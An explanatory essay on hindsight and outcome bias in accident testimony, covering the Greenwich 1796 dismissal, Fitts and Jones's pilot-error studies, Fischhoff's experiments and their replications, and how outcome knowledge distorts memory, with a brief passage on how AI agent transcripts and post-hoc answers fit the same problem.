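# Hindsight Bias and the Local-Rationality Principle in Accident Testimony

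## Accidents, the accounts given afterwards, and the label "human error"

When an aircraft crashes, or a patient dies after receiving the wrong drug, investigators work partly from physical evidence and partly from what people tell them. Almost all of those people already know how the event ended. People with this knowledge, which psychologists call outcome knowledge, tend to overestimate how likely or foreseeable the outcome was beforehand. This tendency is called hindsight bias. Safety researchers have offered the local-rationality principle as one answer to it, which holds that people do what is reasonable given their goals, knowledge and focus of attention at that moment, and that an investigator should therefore ask why an action made sense to the person who took it. Hindsight bias matters in practice because regulators, courts and employers act on what investigators conclude.

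### Who gives an account, and what they know by then

The accounts closest to an accident come from operators, the people whose actions directly affect a hazardous process, such as pilots, nurses and control-room workers, but many others have something to say. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook list those with a stake in an aviation accident as the travelling public, the regulator, pilots, air traffic controllers, airlines, and the makers of the aircraft, its electronics and its software. They also use the field's common image of a system with a "sharp end", where operators work directly with the process, and a "blunt end", where regulators, administrators and suppliers control the resources and create many of the pressures.

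The operator, the investigator and the manager know different things when they describe an accident. At the time, the operator knew only what he or she could see, hear and remember. By the interview, the operator also knows the outcome, such as a patient's death, and usually knows which moment everyone else considers decisive. The investigator, who was not there, has recordings, wreckage and a timeline, and can pick out the one reading in fifty that mattered, but cannot directly observe what the operator was looking at or expecting. The manager probably did not see the event, but knows the procedures and the staffing budget and may have to answer for them.

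A flight data recorder stores the altitude whether or not anyone is thinking about it, but an operator explaining what happened has to reconstruct it from fragments of memory, from how such flights normally go and from whatever he or she has learned since. Even an honest operator cannot reliably tell these sources apart. Woods and Cook report that people in experiments who know an outcome misremember what they themselves knew before it.

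### Two meanings of one phrase

Woods and Cook separate two meanings of "human error." Sometimes the phrase refers to the processes that led a person to act as they did, including how the displays looked, what the person expected, and how many tasks needed attention at once. At other times it is a judgment made afterwards, when somebody looks back, decides that an action was wrong, and names it as the cause. The person making that judgment has a different viewpoint and different information from the person who acted, and psychologists can study the judgment itself as a reaction to failure.

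The confusion matters because a verdict feels like an explanation. There is nearly always someone close to the accident who could have acted differently, and Woods and Cook observe that people tend to stop searching for causes once they find the nearest such person.

In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, the safety researcher Dekker also finds the word "error" ambiguous. People use it for the cause of an accident ("this event was due to human error"), for the event itself ("selecting that mode was an error"), and for a departure from some standard, such as a written procedure or just good airmanship. The number of errors therefore depends on which standard is used. Dekker holds the "new view", which treats human error as a symptom of deeper trouble and the starting point for an investigation, rather than the "old view", which accepts it as a cause and a reason to stop investigating.

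Woods and Cook illustrate the two meanings with two historical cases. Both deserve a detailed account, partly because the original documents are more complicated than the lessons people draw from them.

### Greenwich, 1796

In the winter of 1796 Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, dismissed his assistant, David Kinnebrook. Their timings of stars crossing the meridian, the north–south line through the observatory, differed by 0.8 seconds. *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796* (Mollon and Perkins, 1996) describes how an observer timed such a crossing. He watched the star drift past five vertical wires in the telescope while he listened to a clock that beat once a second. At each wire he noted the star's distance from the wire on the beat before it crossed and on the beat after, then used the ratio of the two distances to work out the fraction of a second. A star three units short of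 the wire on one beat and seven units past it on the next had crossed 0.3 seconds after the first beat.

Maskelyne believed that this method was accurate to about a tenth of a second, so a difference of 0.8 seconds was serious. The Greenwich clock depended on these timings, and estimates of longitude depended on the clock. In print he called Kinnebrook diligent and useful in other respects, and said he was reluctant to part with him. He could not believe that Kinnebrook had kept to the proper method, and supposed that he had fallen into "some irregular and confused method of his own". This is a verdict in Woods and Cook's sense, because Maskelyne took his own timings as the standard and explained the gap between the two observers by Kinnebrook's conduct.

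The German astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel read about the affair some twenty years later and found it hard to believe. *Constant differences*, by the historian Hoffmann (2007), documents his reasoning from his reports and letters. Bessel thought Kinnebrook would have wanted to record the crossings earlier, to come closer to the times that everyone took to be right, but had not managed to. He concluded that a constant difference between two observers could be involuntary, and he went on to measure some. His colleague Walbeck timed the stars 1.04 seconds later than Bessel did, and Argelander about 1.22 seconds later. Both gaps are larger than the one for which Kinnebrook lost his post. In 1823 Bessel wrote to another astronomer, Struve, that he could not tell which of them observed correctly, and that he himself surely did not.

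Woods and Cook present this as progress through better methods, tools and tasks. In Hoffmann's more modest account, astronomers at first mostly worked around the differences between observers by simple means. The astronomer Nicolai, for example, advised that two observers should not relieve each other within a single series of observations.

Mollon and Perkins also examined the final digits, the tenths of a second, in the manuscript record of the timings. By the autumn of 1795 Kinnebrook was rounding most of his entries and seldom estimated a tenth. His timings also varied more than Maskelyne's. The typical spread in the intervals between wires was 269 milliseconds for Maskelyne in May 1794, 353 for Kinnebrook that October and 461 for Kinnebrook a year later. He was therefore a weaker observer than his employer and was getting worse, which gives Maskelyne's suspicion some support. But Kinnebrook's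 letters home describe rebukes over broken equipment and pressure from Maskelyne to marry a Mrs Wilkinson, the niece of a Dr Shepherd. On 10 January 1796 he reported replying that his father advised him to stay single. He lost his job within a fortnight. Mollon and Perkins judge that the pretext for the dismissal was sound but that the real reason may have been different.

The case therefore does not clear Kinnebrook. But Bessel did establish that competent people trying their best can differ by this much, so Maskelyne could not conclude from the gap alone that his assistant was at fault. Kinnebrook's timings did not differ from Maskelyne's by a fixed amount, so Mollon and Perkins suggest that he remembered the clock beat as closer than it was to the moment when the star met the wire. When a click interrupts a spoken sentence, listeners similarly tend to hear it at the break between two clauses.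 If Mollon and Perkins are right, this matters for testimony in general, because even a report on the last second is a reconstruction.

### Pilots and their cockpits, 1947

During the Second World War, an unusual number of American aircraft, especially B-17 bombers, crashed on landing even though the aircraft had no faults and the pilots were well trained. In *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, Walsh (2022) reports that the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the levers for the flaps and the landing gear were side by side and almost indistinguishable. Pilots who meant to move the flaps raised the wheels instead. Pilots did not make this mistake on the C-47, where the two controls were apart and worked differently. Chapanis put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the gear lever and a wedge on the flap lever, and according to Walsh the confusion almost disappeared.

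After the war Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, of the same Air Force laboratory in Ohio, collected pilots' mistakes on a larger scale. Their first study covered 460 errors in operating controls, and they concluded that practically all pilots, whatever their skill or experience, sometimes made such errors. An undated newspaper article, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, appears to summarise this study. Pilots operated the wrong control in half of the errors and confused flaps and wheels in one in eight, yet the headline still attributed most crashes to pilot error.

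The companion study on instruments was published in the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947). Fitts and Jones asked pilots to describe in detail an error they had made, or seen someone else make, in reading an instrument or understanding a signal or instruction. They interviewed fifty pilots individually, using a wire recorder, and fifty more in small groups, and sent printed forms to others. They collected 270 accounts, all anonymous, and sorted them into nine kinds.

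| Kind of error | What the pilot did | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn instruments | Misread a dial with several pointers, or with a pointer and a numbered window | 18% |
| Reversal | Read an indication the wrong way round, so that the correction made things worse | 17% |
| Signals | Missed or misunderstood a hand signal, warning light, horn or radio signal | 14% |
| Legibility | Could not see the markings properly | 14% |
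| Substitution | Took one instrument, or one engine's pointer, for another | 13% |
| Inoperative instrument | Trusted an instrument that was not working | 9% |
| Scale | Gave the wrong value to a mark on the dial | 6% |
| Illusion | Felt a motion that conflicted with the instruments | 5% |
| Forgetting | Did not check an instrument | 4% |

The most common single error was misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet, which thirty-six pilots described. In most of the altimeter cases, the pilot thought he was higher than he was. The instrument had to cover about 40,000 feet in steps of 20, or some 2,000 steps, on a dial less than three inches across, so its designers put three pointers on one face. Another design had one pointer and a small window that showed the number of completed turns. The number moved continuously, so late in each turn the next number was already easier to see than the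 current one, and pilots read the dial one turn too high.

An accident investigator could truthfully have written that the panel showed the correct altitude and that other pilots read it without trouble. Woods and Cook say investigators of the time reasoned in just this way. Fitts and Jones could connect the mistake to the dial. They found it among experienced men too, and 125 of the 270 errors happened to someone flying as first pilot. Woods and Cook conclude from this type of research that researchers can often predict what kind of error people will make, but are very poor at predicting when or how many.

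One account concerns a pilot who took off in a P-47 fighter with a faulty tachometer, the gauge of engine speed. It showed 500 revolutions per minute at full power, and he pushed the engine to its emergency setting when it was already turning at over 3,000. "He should have noticed this malfunction going down the runway", the narrator says, adding that the pilot was apparently watching other planes. This one sentence of testimony contains both meanings of human error, first a verdict on the pilot and then a guess at the process behind his mistake.

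Later retellings tend to omit the study's limits. Fitts and Jones state that they began by assuming that many so-called pilot errors are really due to the design of the instruments, so their tally can illustrate that assumption but hardly test it. The tally contains only errors that somebody noticed, survived or witnessed, and remembered. Of 524 returned printed forms, 187 described an instrument error, and Fitts and Jones suggest that such errors may often go unnoticed or be hard to recall. The accounts also cannot give an error rate, because nobody counted how often pilots read the altimeter correctly. Fitts (1949), in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, later classed the method as a survey technique for finding problems that controlled experiments could then examine. Forty years later, researchers asked drivers and computer users adapted versions of the questions, and reported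 in *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) that the scheme for control errors carried over better than the one for instrument errors.

### AI agents, and two questions

Investigators now have to explain the actions of software as well. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text before it, called the model's context. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model writes a command, for instance to open a file or contact a website, another program carries it out, and the result joins the context for the next step. Many models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. An instance is one running copy with its own context, and a transcript is the record of its inputs, written reasoning and actions. A transcript is more complete than any record a pilot left in 1947, but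 the written reasoning may not be what produced the action. If someone questions an agent after the event, its answers depend on a context that may by then include the outcome, so its position is somewhat like that of the operator at the interview.

This raises the question of how knowing the outcome changes an account, whether the account comes from the person who acted or the person who investigates. It also raises the question of whether anyone can answer "why did it make sense at the time?" or can only produce a plausible story. People struggle to answer because the point of view they had at the time is gone. Much of an AI system's record survives, but it is less clear that the system had a point of view to recover.

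## Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Suppose a doctor sends a patient with chest pain home, and the patient dies that night. A reviewer who learns of the death can misjudge the doctor in two ways. The reviewer may think the death was easier to foresee than it was, which is hindsight bias. Or the reviewer may estimate the odds correctly and still think worse of the decision because the patient died. This is outcome bias, which means judging the same decision, made with the same information, differently depending on how it turned out. The two biases often occur together, and psychologists needed different experiments to tell them apart.

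### The three parts of hindsight bias

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, illustrate the bias with a voter who in August 2008 thought that Barack Obama had about a 60% chance of winning the presidency. After Obama's victory in November, the same voter puts the August chance at 80% or more. The voter is right to be certain in November that Obama won, but wrong to raise the August figure because of it.

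Hindsight bias has three parts. People may think the outcome was inevitable ("it had to happen"), which is a belief about the world. They may think it was foreseeable ("I knew it would happen"), which is a belief about what somebody knew or could have worked out. They may also misremember their own earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"), which a researcher can establish only with a record of that judgment.

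A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. Someone may think that a crash was bound to happen once ice had formed on the wings, but accept that the crew could not have known about the ice. Roese and Vohs cite experiments in which the three parts responded to different influences, though they admit that the evidence is sparse. In their account, memory errors arise mainly because new information mixes with old. The sense of inevitability grows with the quality of the causal story, so a tidy explanation of an accident makes it look more inevitable. The sense that the outcome was foreseeable depends more on how easily an explanation comes to mind and on how people want to see themselves.

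People's wish to look good could affect testimony. Some experiments found less hindsight bias after bad outcomes, and others found more. Roese and Vohs discuss one possible explanation. People who felt in control of events may say they could never have seen the failure coming, which spares them blame, while bystanders say they knew it would happen. If that is right, an operator and a manager could err in opposite directions about how foreseeable the same accident was, without either lying.

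Researchers measure hindsight bias with two designs. In the memory design, each person makes a judgment before the event and tries to recall it afterwards. In the hypothetical design, one group learns the outcome but must answer as if they did not know it, and another group answers without learning it. The difference between the two groups' answers measures the bias.

### Fischhoff's experiments

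The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff used the hypothetical design in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the study that started this research. Students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and fighting on ground that suited them, while the older British commanders were used to war on the plains. Readers assigned probabilities totaling 100% to four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Other passages described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy.

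Fischhoff assigned the readers at random to five groups. The first group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a sentence saying that one of the four outcomes had really happened. The outcome differed by group, so three of the four reports were false. This let him check whether a report made an outcome seem more likely even when the outcome had never occurred.

Readers who were told an outcome judged it more likely. Among English-speaking readers, those who saw no outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory on average, and those who read that the British had won gave them 57.2%. The odds readers gave the British thus rose from about 0.5 to about 1.3, a factor of 2.6. Readers who saw the false report of a Gurkha victory gave the Gurkhas 38.4%, compared with 21.3% from readers who saw no report. Across all the passages and outcomes, the odds rose by an average factor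 of just under 2, and reports of unlikely outcomes had the largest effect. Only 2.1% of the readers who saw an outcome gave it a 100% chance.

Being told an outcome also changed which facts seemed important to readers. One fact in the passage was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In a Hebrew-speaking group, readers given no outcome rated its relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale. Those told that the British had won rated it at 5.78, and those told that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. This may be the more troublesome result for an investigator, who must decide which of several hundred facts belong in a report.

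In the second experiment, 80 statistics students each saw an outcome for every passage, and Fischhoff asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered.

| Experiment | What readers who knew an outcome had to estimate | How often they rated it likelier than readers who did not know it | Average rise |
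|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How likely each outcome had been | 24 of 24 comparisons | 10.8 points |
| 2 | What they would have said without knowing | 13 of 16 | 9.2 points |
| 3 | What others who did not know had said | 14 of 16 | 8.7 points |

The instruction to ignore the outcome therefore removed very little of the effect, and the reduction was not statistically significant in either experiment. Fischhoff concluded that people are largely unaware of how knowing the outcome affects their judgment. However, the experiments show only that people failed to remove the effect, and he allows that some may have noticed it but been unable to undo it. The second experiment's design was also weak, because its comparison group came from the first experiment and consisted partly of students at another university. In its results for the Gurkha war, estimates for two of the four outcomes moved slightly the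 wrong way and those for a third hardly moved, which Fischhoff attributed to chance.

In the third experiment, which had its own comparison group, students who knew how events had ended had to work out how those events had looked to people who did not know the ending. This task is the closest to an investigator's. The students mostly assumed that the others would have given roughly the answers they believed they would have given themselves.

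Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that when people learn the outcome of an event, they immediately fit it into everything else they know about the event, so naturally that they do not notice. He also suggests that people may reason backwards from the outcome and so overlook other ways the event could have gone, just as someone who solves a maze from the exit never sees most of the wrong turns they could have taken from the entrance.

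### Replications and meta-analyses

Psychologists usually express the size of such an effect as *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A *d* of 0.4 means that if one person who knows the outcome and one who does not are picked at random, the one who knows will give it the higher probability about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if the knowledge made no difference.

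Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran what they call "very close replications" of two classic experiments. They first repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a *d* of 0.60. They then repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, in which people read about scientific studies and some of them learned the results. With 608 people, they found a *d* of 0.40. This second replication supports hindsight bias in general but is not further confirmation of Fischhoff's 1975 paper.

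In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) also repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, with 431 people in Brazil. They registered their plan in advance and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. The pooled *d* for all comparisons was 0.12, but the interval printed beside it, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centred on that figure, so it is unclear whether the result rules out zero. They concluded that the original experiment has low replicability.

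FORRT's replication atlas, an online register of repeated studies, lists Chen and colleagues' first study as a success and two others as failures: the Brazilian study and a 2024 study by Pinto. Like the Brazilian team, Pinto examined depressive symptoms, and describes the result in almost the same words. The two studies may well report overlapping work, so counting two failures against one success is probably unfair.

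Both teams tried to run the same experiment, and the smaller Brazilian sample does not explain the disagreement. If Seda and colleagues split their participants evenly among five groups, as Fischhoff's design implies, each comparison had about 86 people per group. A study of that size would detect a *d* of 0.6 about 97% of the time and a *d* of 0.4 about 75% of the time. Something else probably differed, perhaps the population, the translation, or how people understood the odd instruction to answer as if they did not know what they knew, but the cause cannot be determined from these two results. They should reduce confidence that a short passage about a distant event will reliably produce the bias, or produce it at the size Fischhoff reported. They cast much less doubt on the existence of the bias, since the evidence for it comes from many other tasks.

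Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies of hindsight bias and found an average correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. They called this effect small and estimated that the bias would change nobody's decision in some conditions but might change the decisions of up to 7% to 27% of people in others. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found a *d* of 0.39, plus or minus 0.03.

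This average may be too high or too low for accidents. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories, and larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. An accident is a real event with a bad outcome, so the average may be too high. Most of the pooled studies had also appeared in journals, which tend to publish positive results, and this could have raised the average further. On the other hand, accident investigators spend months constructing a causal explanation, and Roese and Vohs think that a good explanation strengthens the bias.

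Fischhoff takes a more confident view in his own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). He reports that researchers have found the bias in many experimental and real settings, and have implicated it in problems with clinical diagnosis, patent evaluation, court judgments and safety engineering. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2016) adds that children, adults and the elderly all show the bias, and that it affects judgments of sights, sounds and tastes. These findings are good evidence that the bias is not limited to one laboratory task. But Fischhoff says he chose studies he especially likes, so his review cannot establish how large the effect is.

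### Learning from an outcome

People with practical experience often object that knowing more after an accident is simply learning. Roese and Vohs answer that new knowledge may properly change what people do now and what they plan next, but that it is an error to use it to judge someone who could not have had it.

A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose the engineers at a chemical plant believe that a certain valve sticks in 2% of operations, about as firmly as if they had watched 50 operations and seen one failure. Statisticians can represent this belief as a Beta(1, 49) distribution, where the first number counts failures and the second counts successes. The estimate is failures divided by the total, here 1/50. An operator then opens the valve and it sticks. The engineers add one failure, which gives Beta(2, 49), and their estimate rises to 2/51, or about 3.9%.

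Anyone planning the next day's work should use the 3.9% estimate, but the operator had only the 2% estimate when opening the valve. An investigator who writes that the operator "should have seen a 30% risk" is showing hindsight bias. Even as an estimate of future risk, 30% is too high after one accident. If the engineers started from the same belief, they would reach 30% only after twenty failures in a row, since 21/70 is 0.3.

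How much one failure should change an estimate depends on how much evidence the estimate was based on. If the engineers' 2% estimate had been closer to a guess, worth five observations instead of fifty, the same failure would have raised it to about 18%. So a large change of mind after an accident doesn't prove bias, but it is a mistake to treat the new estimate as if it had been available beforehand.

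Fischhoff saw that some of the shift in his experiments might be legitimate. Someone who knew of four wars just like the British one, two of which the Gurkhas had won, could reasonably raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances after hearing of another Gurkha victory. Some philosophers go further, and in 2019 Brian Hedden published an article titled *Hindsight bias is not a bias*. One argument for such a position is that an outcome is evidence about how to interpret the earlier evidence. If a reviewer looks at the old gauge readings and sees a 2% risk, an accident is some reason to suspect that the reviewer is misinterpreting them.

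This argument has more force when the question is what the evidence supported than when it is what people at the time thought. Fischhoff's third experiment asked about what people thought. For each of the four events, even readers who had seen a true report of the outcome overestimated how likely uninformed students had thought that outcome was.

Hindsight bias and learning may also come from the same process. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people estimated values for a set of objects and then learned some of the true ones. They later remembered their first estimates as closer to the true values than they had been, and their estimates for new objects improved. If this is typical, nobody could remove the bias entirely without losing some of this learning, which may be why attempts to train people out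 of it have had so little success.

### Outcome bias

A bad outcome can sometimes properly count against a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, point out that a judge often does not know what the decision-maker knew. A bad result is then a reason to suspect that the decision-maker ignored a warning. It is a weak reason, and an investigator can usually do better by checking whether there was a warning. To demonstrate a bias, Baron and Hershey had to rule out this inference, so they gave people everything relevant that the decision-maker had known and added only the outcome.

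In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated such decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). On average, they rated the physician's decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. A reader who accepts the 8% risk but rates the decision lower because the man died shows outcome bias without hindsight bias. Fischhoff's readers showed hindsight bias when they overestimated how likely a British victory had been, but they did not rate anyone's decision.

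Every student in Baron and Hershey's experiment saw both versions of each case, some distance apart, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Even so, in pairs that differed only in outcome, the students rated the successful decision higher 44% of the time and the failed one higher 9% of the time. Baron and Hershey then asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, although all seven had shown the bias.

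Readers of a medical case may suspect that the physician knew something more, so Baron and Hershey also used bets that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, people rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated his choice of the safe $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, although he received $200 either way.

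In another experiment, the better decision followed a loss. A student draws a card from one of two decks and wins $20 if it is red. One deck has equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other, the "mystery" deck, has an unknown mixture. The student draws first from the mystery deck and then switches to the ordinary one. Switching is a poor move after a red card, which suggests that the mystery deck has more reds, and a good move after a black one. Baron and Hershey asked members of a class whether they would let this student choose for them in future. The winning student gained the trust of 13 people and lost that of one, while the losing student, who had reasoned better, gained the trust of three and lost that of 12.

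*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) replicated the effect in a larger sample, giving the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a *d* of 1.10. When the patient made the decision, the *d* was 0.77. These effects are much larger than those for hindsight bias, though they come from a single story. Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether outcomes should count, and only 44 people leaned towards no. Those 44 still showed the bias, with a *d* of 0.64. But most of the others were apparently following their own standard, that a good decision is partly one that works. A warning would hardly help them unless they were first persuaded that this standard is wrong.

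When people aren't told how probable harm was, as is the case outside experiments, outcomes influence blame partly through hindsight bias. Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, report ten experiments with 2,043 people. When an act led to harm, people thought the harm had been more probable, and therefore considered the person more negligent and more to blame. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, attribute the effect of outcomes on moral judgment to such differences in perceived probability. Nobes and colleagues (2023) likewise found that outcomes affected blame mainly through perceived negligence, though they also affected punishment directly.

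These findings also raise a doubt about the heart case. Baron and Hershey concede that people may not believe what they are told, and some readers may have decided that this patient's risk was above 8%. The roulette bets are better evidence for a pure outcome bias, since nobody can know more about a fair wheel than its odds. Even so, a few people may believe that a winner is inherently lucky, as some participants in the medical experiments believed of physicians.

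Experts are also prone to outcome bias. American anaesthesiologists had been studying closed malpractice claims since 1985 to find out how patients came to harm, and the project relied on colleagues' ratings of the care. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* explains that the researchers wanted to know whether those ratings were biased. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had injured a patient. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. A group of 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

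The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. These are large shifts in a judgment that can decide a malpractice claim, and the reviewers are the people courts ask about reasonable care. It is unclear from the study whether the reviewers thought that permanent injuries had been easier to foresee or simply judged the care more harshly, because the cases did not fix the probabilities as Baron and Hershey's did.

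### Reducing the biases

Warning people about these biases does not work. Fischhoff's instruction to disregard the outcome made no significant difference in 1975, and his 2025 review finds that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. Baron and Hershey similarly say that understanding the confusion behind outcome bias is not enough to eliminate it. This is a problem for investigating bodies, because the easiest precaution they can take is to include a paragraph on hindsight bias in the training manual.

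The evidence on considering alternatives, in which people explain how events could have turned out differently, is better but mixed. Roese and Vohs call the method consistently effective. They describe an experiment in which physicians learned a patient's symptoms and the correct diagnosis. Those who also had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. But Guilbault and colleagues found that, across the studies they pooled, attempts to reduce the bias did not produce smaller effects. Because they combined every kind of attempt, their average could hide one good method among several useless ones, but it is still a reason not to expect much.

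Asking people for two alternative explanations reduced the bias in several experiments, but asking for ten could backfire. People found it hard to think of ten and took the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend asking for two or three at most. They also warn that thoughts such as "if she had trained harder, she would have won" can make the actual outcome seem more inevitable, because they supply a neat cause for it even though they name another outcome. An investigator who asks only what the operator should have done differently may therefore make the bias worse.

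Experience in a field does not reliably protect people from hindsight bias. The 1991 meta-analysis found less hindsight bias among people familiar with the task, but the 2004 meta-analysis, which included more studies of the question and defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and the bias.

Other methods direct attention to the decision-maker's position. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and others in which people showed less outcome bias after focusing on the decision-maker's intentions before giving a rating. Baron and Hershey suggest re-analysing bad outcomes from the decision-maker's point of view, and Fischhoff writes in his review that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives "might help". His caution is appropriate, because the idea is promising but has much less evidence behind it than the bias itself.

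Withholding the outcome is the surest way to avoid these biases, because people cannot project backwards what they do not know. Fischhoff's uninformed readers judged the same facts without the extra ten points or so that knowing the outcome added to other readers' estimates. If Caplan and colleagues' reviewers had not known how severe the injuries were, severity could not have influenced their ratings. A hospital could remove the outcome from a case file before sending it to outside reviewers.

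Reviewers who aren't told the outcome can often guess that something went wrong, since, as Baron and Hershey note, people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well. Mixing in cases that ended harmlessly would make guessing harder. Selecting the facts for the file is a more difficult problem, because whoever selects them generally knows the outcome. Fischhoff's readers changed their minds about which facts were relevant once they learned who had won, so even a reviewer who doesn't know the outcome may be reading a selection of facts that points towards it.

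## What operators remember once they know the outcome

A hospital can hide the outcome of a case from outside reviewers, but the nurse who was at the bedside already knows it. Yet investigators mostly want to know what the nurse noticed and expected beforehand. Psychologists study how knowing an outcome affects memory with the memory design, which compares people's predictions with what they remember predicting after they learn the outcome.

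### Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), a report that became a journal article the next year, used President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in the first half of 1972. Before each visit, students at two Israeli universities gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and the Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme.

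Two weeks or several months later, the students received an unexpected second questionnaire that asked them to recall their original probabilities. If they could not remember one, they were to give the figure they would have given on the eve of the visit. They then marked which events they thought had happened. This step was useful because the students often disagreed with each other and with the press, and a false belief about an outcome could distort memory as easily as a true one.

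For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. For events they believed had not happened, 57% mostly remembered giving lower ones, a share that could easily be due to chance. The lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers suggest a large shift. A student who had given an event a 30% chance would remember giving it about 65% after concluding that it had happened, and about 26% after concluding that it had not. Some of the points used to fit those lines come from five or fewer judgments, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

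For events that students believed had happened, the share who showed the bias rose from 67% after two weeks to 84% after several months. For events they believed had not happened, it fell from 64% to 51%. Later accounts simplify these findings. A 1999 CIA chapter on intelligence analysis describes the bias as growing with time for both kinds of event. Bernstein and colleagues write that students who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely later recalled thinking it likely, but Fischhoff and Beyth give no result for that item.

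One weakness of the study is that only 53% of the students who made predictions were in class for the second questionnaire, so the researchers had to post it to the others. But ordinary forgetting is a poor explanation for the results, because people who have forgotten a number tend to guess towards the middle of the scale, whichever way the event turned out.

The shift also made the past look less surprising than it had been. The students reported that 16% of the events they had given a 5% chance happened, but that very few of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance did. Fischhoff and Beyth describe how a person who gave a danger a 30% chance, but remembers giving it 50%, may conclude that he more or less knew it was coming and failed to prepare. An operator who said this would be sincerely confessing to negligence when he had really been uncertain.

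Operators seldom put a number on their expectations, which probably makes their hindsight bias worse. Fischhoff and Beyth asked some students who had made no predictions what they would have predicted, and found much the same bias. The CIA chapter describes a later Fischhoff experiment with factual questions, in which people exaggerated their earlier knowledge more when they had never answered the questions than when they were trying to recall answers they had given.

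### Why the memory changes

Learning the outcome probably does not completely erase the original judgment. Bernstein and colleagues cite experiments in which hindsight bias disappeared once people learned that the "correct" answer was not to be trusted. This is hard to explain if the outcome overwrites the old judgment and leaves nothing to recall, as the strong form of one explanation holds.

A weaker version holds that the old judgment survives but becomes harder to recall. People recall their original answers less often after learning the correct ones. The bias is larger when they have heard the correct answer three times instead of once. It is smaller a week after they hear the answer than immediately afterwards, perhaps because they have begun to forget it. An operator's bias is unlikely to fade this way, since few people forget an accident they were part of.

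People who cannot recall a judgment have to reconstruct it, and they may use the outcome as an anchor, a starting point from which they adjust too little. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of someone who guesses that the Eiffel Tower is 100 metres high and then learns that it is 324. When asked for the original guess, this person starts from 324, works downwards and stops at 200. Fischhoff and Beyth favoured an explanation of this kind. They thought people might also try to return to their earlier state of mind and only partly succeed.

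The remaining explanation is that people rebuild their earlier judgment using what they have learned since. Suppose you guess that a jam doughnut contains 15 grams of sugar, then read that it contains 29. You have learned something about doughnuts, and probably about cakes and pastries too. If you are later asked for your first guess and can't remember it, you judge the doughnut again with what you now know and say 25. Anchoring could produce the same answer, so to tell the two apart, researchers need to teach people about the subject without giving them the answer.

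Gross, Kreis and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation*, tested how well people remembered their own estimates of countries' populations. After estimating, one group saw the true figures, a second saw true figures for different countries, and a third saw the right figures with a false label, such as film budgets. Remembered estimates moved towards the truth in the first two groups but not in the third, although the third group had seen the numbers that should have served as anchors.

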